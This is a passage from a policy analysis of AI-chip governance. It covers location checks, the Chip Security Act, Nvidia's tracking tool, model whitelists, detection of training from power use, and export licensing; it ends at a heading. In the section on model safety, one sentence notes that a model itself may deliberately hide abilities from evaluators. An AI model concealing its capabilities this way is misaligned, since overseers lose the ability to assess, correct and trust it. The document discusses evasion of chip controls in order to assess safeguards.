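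The regulator needs a register of where each chip is supposed to be. A reply from within 200 km of Kuala Lumpur is of little use unless someone knows whether the chip belongs there. The register also has to stay accurate when chips are resold, since a chip may pass through several owners.

A more serious attack would be to extract the chip's private key. The owner could then use a small computer near the landmark server to sign the replies while the chip itself worked in another country, and the replies would arrive quickly enough to pass the timing check. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes also identifying each chip by physical quirks of its hardware, so that the key alone would not be enough. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. A national scheme would have to distinguish millions of chips of the same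 model, even after years of wear and when owners might be trying to imitate a particular chip.

A chip's location also does not reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, an essay opposed to tracking, gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or might belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The chip's replies would be the same in both cases. The essay also argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale. This objection is weaker, because a check every few days would usually be enough to notice that a chip has left the country. Only rules on cloud services can deal with the problem of remote customers.

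### Inspectors, cameras and company declarations

The alternatives are to visit the chips, look at them over a video link, or accept a company's word. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) compares these and several other methods on four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It rates timing and physical inspection as the most feasible. It judges timing more robust than video inspections, inventory software or asking owners to post chips in for examination. Compared with physical inspection, it finds timing more cost-effective and easier to extend as the number of chips grows.

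CSET's summary of its findings describes the total cost only as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS estimates that a purely software-based system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The two judgements are compatible because CSET's preferred system also includes inspectors who follow up suspicious results, and a software estimate would not include their salaries.

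The software's $1 million cost comes to $10 per chip if spread over 100,000 chips. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* values 1,700 advanced chips at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each, so the software would add about 0.04% to the price. If the true cost were a hundred times higher, it would add about 4%.

Inspections are expensive per chip mainly at small sites. In a hypothetical case where each visit costs $20,000 and inspectors come four times a year for three years, the 12 visits cost $240,000. That is $12 a chip for the 20,000-chip cluster, about the same as the software, but $3,750 a chip, or 15% of the purchase price, for a customer with 64 chips. Visits therefore make sense for large clusters, which are also the ones that can support a large training run, and timing checks make sense for the many smaller buyers.

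An inspector can do things that a server can't, such as count chips that are switched off and check serial numbers. But an inspection shows only what was there that day, and the owner might have brought in borrowed chips. Video is cheaper but easier to fake, and IAPS mentions synthetic footage as one way to do so. It suggests using timing as the first check, followed by a video call or visit if something looks wrong.

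Having companies declare where their chips are takes the least work. Amazon, for example, could certify each year that every chip in its foreign data centres was still there. Such a declaration may be reasonable from a company that owns and runs the building and has a great deal to lose by lying, but it is worth very little from a shell company set up to buy chips for someone else.

CSET would let companies choose among the methods at first, so that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls, could see which worked before making any compulsory. It would make one body responsible for knowing where every chip should be and reporting any in the wrong place. A third party certified by BIS would run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but says the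 checks' shortcomings have had too little attention.

### The Chip Security Act

In an export rule of early 2025, the Commerce Department, BIS's parent agency, named timing as one acceptable way for some foreign data-centre operators to show that chips had not moved. The Chip Security Act would go further by ordering the department to require some form of location check on exported AI chips generally. The Senate version, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), dates from 8 May 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a House version a week later with seven co-sponsors from both parties, including Bill Foster.

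The original bill gave the department 180 days to require location checks. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) by the end of August 2025 allowed a year. Another draft from that summer added on-site audits and company certifications to the permitted methods. On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

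Huizenga then sought a faster route through Congress for the chip bill, filing it in June as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. Members try to attach other measures to the defence bill because it almost never fails. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) records that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed their own version by mid-October. Negotiators had to reconcile the two.

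On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills in the legislative package. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that his was the last approval needed, that the bills had changed little and that the package could appear within days. The Act was likely to become law, but both chambers still had to vote on the package and the president had to sign it.

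Until negotiators release the final text, the version of *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* filed on 28 June (Huizenga, 2026) is the best guide to what the Act would require. Its deadlines all run from the day the Act becomes law. The dates below assume that the president signs the Act on 31 December 2026.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on which mechanisms it plans to require | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
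| Commerce proposes regulations | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule, and exported chips must have a mechanism | 1 year | 31 December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | 31 December 2028 |
| Commerce may require stronger mechanisms | 2 years after the assessment | 31 December 2030 |

Some of the wording had softened since March. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which required the final rule to include a duty to tell BIS when a check could not confirm that a chip was in a permitted place. Under the June text, the rule "may include" this duty. This is a large change, because a failed check achieves nothing if nobody has to report it.

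The law would also leave the choice of method to Commerce. The department could choose timing through a landmark server, periodic on-site audits, declarations by reliable companies or anything else that gives "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country. It could also set different requirements for different regions and buyers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, sees this flexibility as a strength because audits would let data centres with no internet connection comply.

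For a company's declaration to count, the Commerce Department would have to find that the company kept continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. A large American cloud company could probably meet that test for its own buildings abroad without installing any tracking.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits. An owner who knows the date can move chips in or out beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors also make short-notice visits. This criticism of the wording is fair, but Commerce could require short-notice audits in its regulations.

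### Which chips would the Act reach?

The June text covers advanced chips, and computers containing them, in export-control categories 3A090, 4A090 and 5A002.z, plus close equivalents. It exempts central processors, network switches and anything not designed or marketed for data centres, so it would not cover an ordinary consumer GPU.

Chips inside the United States are exempt whatever their type. The duty arises only when someone exports a chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country, which in export law means a change of user or use. Three identical chips sold in 2025 would therefore fare differently:

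- One in Texas would need no mechanism, however often it changed hands within the country.
- One in a Malaysian data centre would need none as long as the same company kept it there for the same purpose.
- If that company sold the chip to another Malaysian firm after the rule took effect, the sale would count as a transfer and the chip would need a mechanism.

The Act would therefore reach some legacy chips, but only when they moved or changed hands. Honest owners who reported a sale would be the most likely to trigger the duty. Under a separate clause, Commerce could verify the location and ownership of chips that "have been exported" in the broad sense, and keep a record of where each one is and who uses it. Nothing in the clause limits it to future exports, so Commerce could arguably check chips already abroad without making their owners install anything. Commerce would not have to use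 this power, but Rehman thinks it should be required to, because the records could later help to verify a treaty.

The text stops Commerce from using the Act to require kill switches, geofencing (which disables a chip outside a permitted area) or location mechanisms that involve physical changes to hardware. The limit on hardware changes keeps costs down and spares manufacturers a redesign. It also means that checking the location of a chip without suitable security features would depend on visits or company declarations, since nobody could oblige the manufacturer to add those features.

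Commerce could waive the requirements if it decided, with three other departments, that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security. It would also have to find that its existing powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips that lacked such mechanisms. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. A government that wanted to help Nvidia compete abroad might find these conditions easier to meet if Huawei's exports grew.

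### Nvidia's tracking tool

In December 2025, while Congress was negotiating, Nvidia was privately demonstrating software that estimated a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Customers would decide whether to install it. The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026.

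TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes how Fleet Intelligence works. An open-source program on each server reads data about the chips, such as their condition and identity, and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The system supports Hopper chips, which include the H100, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but only the two newer generations can back up their reports with attestation. With an H100, the auditor therefore has to place more trust in the owner's server, which a smuggler would control.

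Nvidia moved from offering the tool to requiring it in two steps. In early November 2026, it began to require enrolment from cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, it announced that it would extend the requirement to "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

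Some buyers may welcome Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server supplier with a base in Malaysia, said his company would readily promise to use it if that helped customers get approval for chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He was less happy about extra checks for customers who had already passed screening.

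Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a figure nobody outside the company has checked. Nvidia has not published the size of its installed base, but the tool probably covers a very small part of all the chips in use. Even if each of those GPUs counted as 2.5 H100s, a generous assumption, they would amount to 250,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 8% of what Nvidia shipped in the last quarter of 2025 alone, on the Voronoi estimate given earlier.

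The announcement also left out most of the details needed to enforce the requirement. Voltgrid News found no start date, no list of chip models and nothing about what would happen to a company that refused. Nvidia has not explained exactly how auditors will verify a chip's location. Nvidia sells the chips, runs the service that receives the data and decides which customers must join. CSET recommends that an independent body operate the system instead, because a seller may not want to discover that a good customer has been reselling its products.

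### The argument over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia privately told him that tracking is feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

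Nvidia's own conduct is better evidence. It was demonstrating location software three months before the SIA called such mandates potentially infeasible, and eight months after that objection it decided to require some customers to use the software. The SIA's position is also hard to reconcile with the bill that the committee passed that month, which already allowed on-site audits, a method that has been used and tested before.

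This supports Foster only in part. It is clearly feasible to estimate which country a chip is in when its owner has installed the software and wants to pass an audit. Doing the same for every exported AI chip by the end of 2027 is a bigger job, and Nvidia's 100,000 GPUs are only a start. AMD and other designers would have to build their own systems or share one. Nobody has yet shown publicly that a location check can withstand tampering by an owner with a laboratory, a stolen key and a shipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

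The SIA would have had a stronger case if it had argued that the checks might be insecure, since a regulator could then end up trusting false reports. Some cheating would be tolerable if Commerce used the mechanism to choose which sites to inspect, but not if it were the sole condition for selling large numbers of chips to a risky buyer. Under the June text, Commerce would have 210 days to tell Congress which mechanisms it planned to require, and it could leave out timing checks.

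## Could a chip tell permitted AI work from forbidden AI work?

A chip can pass every location check and still be used to write malware. Some proposals would therefore block chips from running any AI model that an authority has not approved.

### Approved models only

In a 2025 Effective Altruism Forum thread, *Share AI safety ideas both crazy and not 2*, one contributor wanted manufacturers to add a blacklist of dangerous models to GPU firmware, or a whitelist of approved models if the dangerous ones became too numerous to list. Nvidia would control which models could run, much as Apple controls its App Store, and might take 15–30% of what commercial models earned. The contributor also wanted Nvidia to replace existing GPUs with sealed ones that could output only text or images and probably could not use the internet or other tools.

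A blacklist that identified models by their hashes would be easy to defeat. Someone could change one weight out of several billion, by too little to affect the model's answers, and the file would have a hash that is not on the list. Under a whitelist, the same change would make the chip reject the file.

*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* (August 2026) makes a more specific proposal, in which a GPU would load only models that had a certificate from a compliance authority. The proposal responds to worries about open-weight models, which anyone can run without the developer's monitoring because the weights are published. It compares the certificates to the HTTPS certificates that websites obtain to show that they encrypt visitors' data.

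The proposal does not specify who would issue the certificates, and it acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to establish that a model is safe. It suggests checking "model integrity" instead, meaning that the GPU would confirm only that the file was the developer's original release. This assumes that AI companies generally build in decent safeguards and that the danger comes from people who later remove them. The HTTPS comparison suits this smaller aim quite well, since a web certificate confirms which domain a browser has reached but can be issued to a fraudulent site.

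Nvidia would put the check in CUDA, its software for running programs on GPUs. Newer GPUs tend to need recent versions of CUDA, so owners of new hardware could not simply keep using an old version. But CUDA runs on a computer the owner controls, so a determined owner could try to remove the check. One reader suggested building the check into the chip, as Apple does to block unsigned software. The author reports building a proof of concept with SEV-SNP, a security feature of AMD processors, because CUDA's code is not public. SEV-SNP protects programs on a server's main processor, so the prototype is not evidence that a GPU could block a model.

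### The same arithmetic

One objection is that GPUs multiply matrices for chatbots, weather forecasts and video games. The operation is the same in each case, so a chip cannot determine the purpose of a single multiplication from the operation itself.

This is a serious problem for a chip that has to recognise AI from its arithmetic. A whitelist avoids it, at least at first, because the chip checks the model file before any arithmetic starts. Much of the technology for this already exists. OpenSSF, an open-source security group, publishes a signing format that lists every file in a model with its hash, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer (which splits text into pieces the model can process). One signature covers the whole list, so changing any file invalidates the signature. Nvidia signs the models in its own catalogue this way, and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*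 announced a tool that lets other developers do the same.

These tools help careful users check what they have downloaded, but they don't stop anyone from running an unsigned model. To prevent that, the chip would have to reject every program that skipped the check, as a games console does. The approved programs would also have to be quite limited. If the authority approved a physics package that let users multiply any matrices, someone could load a chatbot's weights into it as if they were physics data and run the model one multiplication at a time, while the chip detected only an approved program.

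The authority would therefore have to review general scientific software as well as AI models, and researchers could not run new code until somebody had signed it. This would severely disrupt work at a university laboratory, though a company that serves the same few models for months might tolerate it.

*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) proposes an extreme version of this idea, "One Model, One Chip", which builds a single neural network into the circuits. The design is meant to run models efficiently on consumer devices, but it would also mean the chip could not switch to an unapproved model. However, every new version of the model would need a new chip.

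### Recognising training from its power use

Workload classification lets any program run and tries to identify what the program is doing from physical signs such as power use. Training differs from inference in ways that are hard to hide completely. After processing some text, a training program works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computing as the first pass. It then updates the weights, a step limited by memory speed, so the chip's power draw briefly dips.

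Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already report, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They collected 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, and disguised nearly half of the training runs. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time about whether a chip was training, and wrongly labelled 3.06% of other work as training. It did much worse against some disguises that were missing from the examples it had learned from.

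More detailed measurements can greatly slow the programs being measured. Rahman and Tajdari cite WAVE, another 2026 system, which identified types of inference with 87–93% accuracy but made programs take at least 13 times as long.

With a 3.06% error rate, a single check of a data centre running inference on 20,000 chips would wrongly flag about 610 of them. A big training run lasts for weeks, so inspectors could ignore chips flagged only once. But that wouldn't help if the errors were systematic, for example if an unusual but innocent program looked like training on every chip at every check.

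The readings also reach the regulator through software that the owner may control, and a dishonest owner could replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their method needs hardware to protect and sign the readings and to confirm that the monitoring program is genuine.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200, so they didn't have to rely on the owner's software. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. They also tested four ways to disguise training, which cut training speed by 28% to 69%. A similar slowdown would stretch the 145-day run described earlier to between 200 and 470 days.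 These results came from one chip, and inspectors would need to install such sensors in data centres and protect them from tampering.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method closer to a whitelist. The inspector records the chip's supply current during permitted work, then flags anything that looks different, so the detector needs no examples of cheating. In tests using 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training. It also caught all 188 hidden training episodes in a continuous test, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

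The result is impressive, but the AI model had only 168 million parameters, and one false alarm is too few to estimate a rate precisely. If every chip in the 20,000-chip cluster produced false alarms at the observed rate, inspectors would get about 2,300 an hour. The monitor also depends on accurate initial recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. If an owner secretly trained a model during the recordings, the monitor could later miss hidden training without any sign of a problem.

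Measuring a whole data centre's power use from outside would be much less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a method for this, but all of its power traces come from a mathematical model, so its results can't be compared with measurements on real chips.

Even an accurate classifier would not solve the problem Shavit raised, because it could not tell a useful training run from a criminal one. A ban on all training at a site would be easier to enforce, but Ansari warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being reliable. Models can increasingly gain ability from extra computing while they answer, without any change to their weights.

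### Who says a model is safe?

A whitelist also needs somebody to decide which models belong on it. Hardware can prove that a particular test took place, but no existing test can establish that a model is safe.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that tests AI models inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a computer whose contents the owner cannot read or alter. The developer supplies an encrypted model and the auditor an encrypted test. The TEE runs the test and signs a record containing the score and the hashes of the model and test. Customers can later use attestation to confirm that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

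The prototype ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors, which cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of text), compared with $0.12 on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a GPU version to cost about five times as much as normal use. They also had to compress (quantise) the model's weights. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. A TEE can prove that the compressed model came from the original, but testing the compressed model gives only approximate evidence about the original.

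Passing a test is also weak evidence of safety. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that evaluators may not find all of a model's abilities, and that the developer or the model itself may deliberately hide some of them. They think it may be impossible to rule this out for sufficiently advanced systems.

Safety also depends partly on how people use a model. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it. An explanation of how a computer worm spreads could help a defender or an attacker. The chip produces the same text for both and has no information about what the reader will do with it.

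### What hardware can check

In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple hope that hardware could eventually prove more about a model's history, such as how much computation its training used or that its training data excluded material useful for biological weapons. They estimate that a three-year programme costing about $30 million could develop the technology far enough for industry to take over. Someone would still have to decide whether excluding that material had made the model safe.

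| Question | What hardware could contribute | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing did a chip do? | Protected counters | What the work produced |
| How many chips worked together? | Limits on network links | Whether sites cooperate slowly |
| Which program and model ran? | Hashes and attestation | Whether either is dangerous |
| Did a declared test run? | A result signed in a TEE | Whether the test measured the danger |
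| Was the chip training? | Power and other readings, with errors | What the training was for |
| What did the user intend? | No known method | The user's purpose |
| Was an output harmful? | Proof that a filter ran | Whether the filter was right |

A limit on cluster size doesn't require the chip to identify the work it is running. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to the outside. The slow connection would be enough to send text answers to users, but not to exchange the data needed for efficient training across many groups.

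Auditors can also check that a declared model produced a declared answer by running it again. Small rounding differences used to force them to accept approximate matches, so cheats could hide extra work. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that an auditor with the right information can reproduce the result exactly, even on a different type of Nvidia GPU. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes a check that needs less computation and adds about 1% to the time a model takes to answer, but it does not prove that the whole calculation was correct.

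Intent is the hardest item in the table. Ma and Forzani, whose circuits slow a chip down, say that nobody can reliably verify a model's intent, and they let a separate system decide whether to trigger the slowdown.

### Fine-tuning an approved model

Suppose a hospital owns a chip that accepts only signed models. It fine-tunes an approved model with 8 billion weights to summarise patients' notes:

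1. The chip checks the signatures on the training program and the model, then loads both.
2. The first update changes the weights in memory. They no longer match the approved hash, but a chip that checks files only when loading them would not detect this. The training program must therefore refuse to answer users' prompts, or the hospital could use the altered model without ever saving it.
3. The program saves the new weights, which have a new hash. The settings and tokenizer are unchanged, but one signature covers the whole list of files, so somebody must sign a new list before the chip will load the model.
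4. If the hospital then compresses the model to make it cheaper to run, it creates another set of weights, which needs another signature.

Many owners would instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The original signature would stay valid even though the add-on changed the model's behaviour. The chip would therefore also have to require a signature on the add-on that specifies which model it can be used with.

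Some of this signing could be automatic. Schnabl and colleagues' TEE can already certify that a compressed model came from a particular original, and they suggest extending the method to fine-tuning. In the Coalition for Secure AI's three maturity levels for model signing, signatures first protect individual models, then record how one model derives from another, and finally support automatic policy checks. Sharif's Internet-Draft, an individual proposal and not an agreed standard, treats fine-tuning and compression as separate stages. Sharif notes that signatures on model files do not cover where the training data came from.

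A complete record could prove that the hospital started with an approved model and used a particular program and set of data. But a version of that model trained to help with malware could have an equally valid record, so somebody would still have to decide which version to approve.

The original developer could approve fine-tuned models. It knows the model best, but it may have no interest in checking a hospital's version, or may have stopped supporting the model. Nvidia could decide, but that would give one company power over what its customers' models may do. A public authority would be more accountable but probably slower. Assuming it received 1,000 fine-tuned models a day and spent two hours on each, it would need 250 reviewers working eight-hour days. Letting owners sign their own models after an automatic test would be much faster, but would rely on tests that cannot establish safety.

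The August 2026 proposal would reduce the burden by covering only models at or above ASL-3, a level Anthropic introduced for models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Hobbyists and researchers could then modify weaker models freely. However, a chip cannot determine from an unsigned file how capable a model is. It could use the number of weights as a rough guide, but small models are becoming more capable. Unless exempt models also needed signatures, anyone with a small but dangerous model could pass it off as exempt.

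## How would licences for chip owners, data centres and cloud customers work?

Legal licensing forbids an activity, such as exporting a chip or training a very large model, unless an authority has approved the person, the site or the transaction. The regulator can ask the owner beforehand what a program is for, which a chip cannot detect, and withhold permission if the answer is unconvincing. Unless the law also requires an operating licence inside the chip, the hardware will still run without approval, and owners comply because they fear the penalty.

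### Four places to ask for permission

A company that wants to train a model on 20,000 chips has to buy them and house them in a data centre, or rent them from someone who has, and then start the run. A government could require permission at any of these points. In outline, the licences would look like this:

| Point of control | Trigger | Information required | Regulator | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
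| Buying or exporting chips | A sale or shipment of listed chips | The buyer, its owners and the intended use | Export-control agency | Refusal, and no further chips |
| Operating a data centre | Chips or power above a set level | Location, number of chips, electricity use and security | Industry or digital ministry | Fines or closure |
| Renting computing power | A customer's share above a set level | The customer's identity, owners and purpose | Export-control agency, relying on the cloud company's checks | Loss of service, and no further chips for the cloud company |
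| Starting a training run | Planned operations above a set level | Expected abilities, risks, security and tests | AI regulator | A halt to the run, and no further chips |

An export agency reviews a chip's transfer to a new owner and may learn nothing about the chip afterwards. A data-centre regulator can request information about the same chip for years, but may not learn whose programs it runs. Cloud companies know who pays them, so rules on renting chips usually require them to identify their customers, as banks must. Only a training licence covers the training run itself, and enforcing it depends on the other three kinds of rule, because a regulator who doesn't know where the large clusters are cannot tell whether someone has started a run without a licence.

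*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how training licences could develop in stages. At first, developers would notify the government of a planned training run. Later, they would also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear power station operators do. Eventually, they might have to wait for approval before starting the run, as companies do before launching a rocket. They could also need separate approval to release the finished model, after independent testers had examined it.

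To catch undeclared training runs, auditors would receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres were using their chips. They could also send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with a secret training run might respond late. The test would not reveal what the chip was computing.

Belfield's main sanction is to stop a company that refuses oversight from accumulating the chips for a frontier run. This threat is strong against a developer that needs new chips every year but weaker against one that already has enough. The owner of the 20,000-chip cluster, for example, could finish its 145-day run before any delivery was withheld.

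### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

The same bargain could apply to countries. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which the states that make advanced AI chips would export large quantities only to countries that complied with international safeguards on AI development. A new International AI Agency would help set the safeguards and check compliance. Belfield models the agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that have not accepted inspections. Because chip production is concentrated, Belfield thinks the agreement would need only a small group of active members, drawn from the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

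The agreement would grow out of existing export controls in four phases:

1. Every advanced chip gets a unique identity, and its makers, sellers and resellers report each transfer to a registry that follows the chip from factory to destruction. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Each recorded holder becomes responsible for the chip. If it turns up somewhere forbidden, the last holder on record has to answer for it. Inspectors audit the register at random.
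3. New chips must include security features, which could range from location verification to remote enforcement.
4. Members withhold advanced chips from countries that do not take part in the agency.

Belfield argues that random audits would probably be enough, because a frontier cluster needs so many chips. Such audits would be likely to detect large diversions. If an owner had diverted 5% of a 20,000-chip cluster, an inspector who checked 100 random chips would have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one missing. If the owner had diverted only 20 chips, the chance would be about 10%.

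Belfield acknowledges that the proposal has drawbacks. It would give excluded countries more reason to smuggle chips or build their own, and large buyers such as Saudi Arabia might resent a system that allowed only some countries to have the technology. China could see the proposal as hostile, although it would also give China a way to regain access to chips it cannot now buy.

Belfield replied in 2024 that most assessments found relatively little smuggling. That reply is less convincing now, because in 2026 the US government imposed new licence requirements on five countries after judging the risk of diversion unacceptable.

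Belfield also argues that nobody can escape the agreement by stockpiling chips, since they become outdated within a few years or even months. This argument is convincing for a country that wants to compete with the leading developers, but not for one that only wants a fixed, dangerous capability.

### Malaysia's planned law

Malaysia has become one of the largest importers of AI chips, and in November 2026 its government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their chips, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The law would require data centres to disclose how much electricity they use and how many GPUs they import. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, later said that the requirement would cover only GPUs subject to US export controls, as The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*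 reports. The digital ministry is also drafting a Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill, which it expects to present to parliament in 2027.

The disclosure rule would require owners to declare their chips but not to get permission to keep them, so it would create a register rather than a licence. Even a register may be hard to complete. Colocation companies rent out space and power for other people's machines, and an analyst quoted by The Straits Times said they may have little idea who ultimately uses the computing capacity. Johari's ministry did not yet have details of the operators' customers in China. The ministry could use a count of chips to locate the hardware, but it would need the operators' customer records to learn who was renting it.

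### The diffusion rule and the March 2026 draft

The United States has the most developed licensing system, but it applies to exports. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), before November 2026 exporters needed a licence to send advanced GPUs to about 40 countries, or to a company headquartered in China anywhere in the world. Most of the debate since has been about buyers those rules didn't cover.

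The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, would have extended licensing worldwide. It would have left close allies such as Britain and Canada largely free to buy, limited how many chips a middle group of countries could import without specific licences, and shut out a third group. It also controlled exports of the weights of advanced AI models and created an approval scheme for trusted data centres.

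The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,832. Each customer could have received 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). That is equivalent to about 1,700 H100s. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

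A possible replacement emerged in March 2026, and it would also have covered allies. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* describes three tiers of order, measured in Nvidia GB300 chips. Orders of up to 1,000 chips would go through a simplified process, and larger orders would need advance approval and an export licence. Buyers of 200,000 or more would also have to invest in American data centres and might have to accept on-site inspections. The United Arab Emirates had already agreed to invest a dollar in American infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own. The Commerce Department abandoned the draft, and the rule it issued in November has no such tiers.

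### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, closes a gap that had let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not legally buy. It also formally repeals the diffusion rule. The text uses the term "Super Intelligence", which an executive order has substituted for "artificial intelligence".

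The central provision requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of those companies count too. National Law Review calculates that it takes 758 of Nvidia's H100s, or 223 of its newer B300s, to cross the threshold.

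Suppose a data centre in Germany rents 800 H100s to the subsidiary of a Chinese company and wants to buy more. The 800 chips total about 12.7 million TPP, so the supplier must apply for a licence, and officials will decide the application on its merits. The supplier must also obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to share these checks, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt.

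The rule also covers chips that are already installed, which few rules do. It restricts whom these chips may serve but requires no change to the hardware. A foreign data centre that begins to provide this much computing to a Chinese company needs authorisation for the change of use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this applies even if the present owner had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

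A smaller data centre could still need a licence under an older rule. BIS now says that a 2023 rule has always required one when a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. A site with only 400 H100s would be far below the new threshold, but under this reading it would need a licence if it rented 300 of them to one Chinese customer. BIS wants companies that had read the 2023 rule more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable".

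Exporters now need a licence to send any advanced chip to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. If the recipient or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States, the exporter files monthly reports instead. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. Factories also have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for an unapproved designer is not controlled, which makes it harder for a Chinese company to have its design manufactured abroad.

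The threshold for remote access, 758 H100s, is too low to enforce through outside surveillance. That many chips would fill 95 servers and draw a little under one megawatt, about a tenth of what satellites can reliably detect, so BIS will depend on suppliers and data centres to check their own customers. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of 29 unconnected operators and have more than 20,000 in total, without any operator crossing the limit. The rule does add together "linked data centers" that pool their computing over a network, but an operator may not know that a customer has joined its 700 chips to others.

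### What Congress may add

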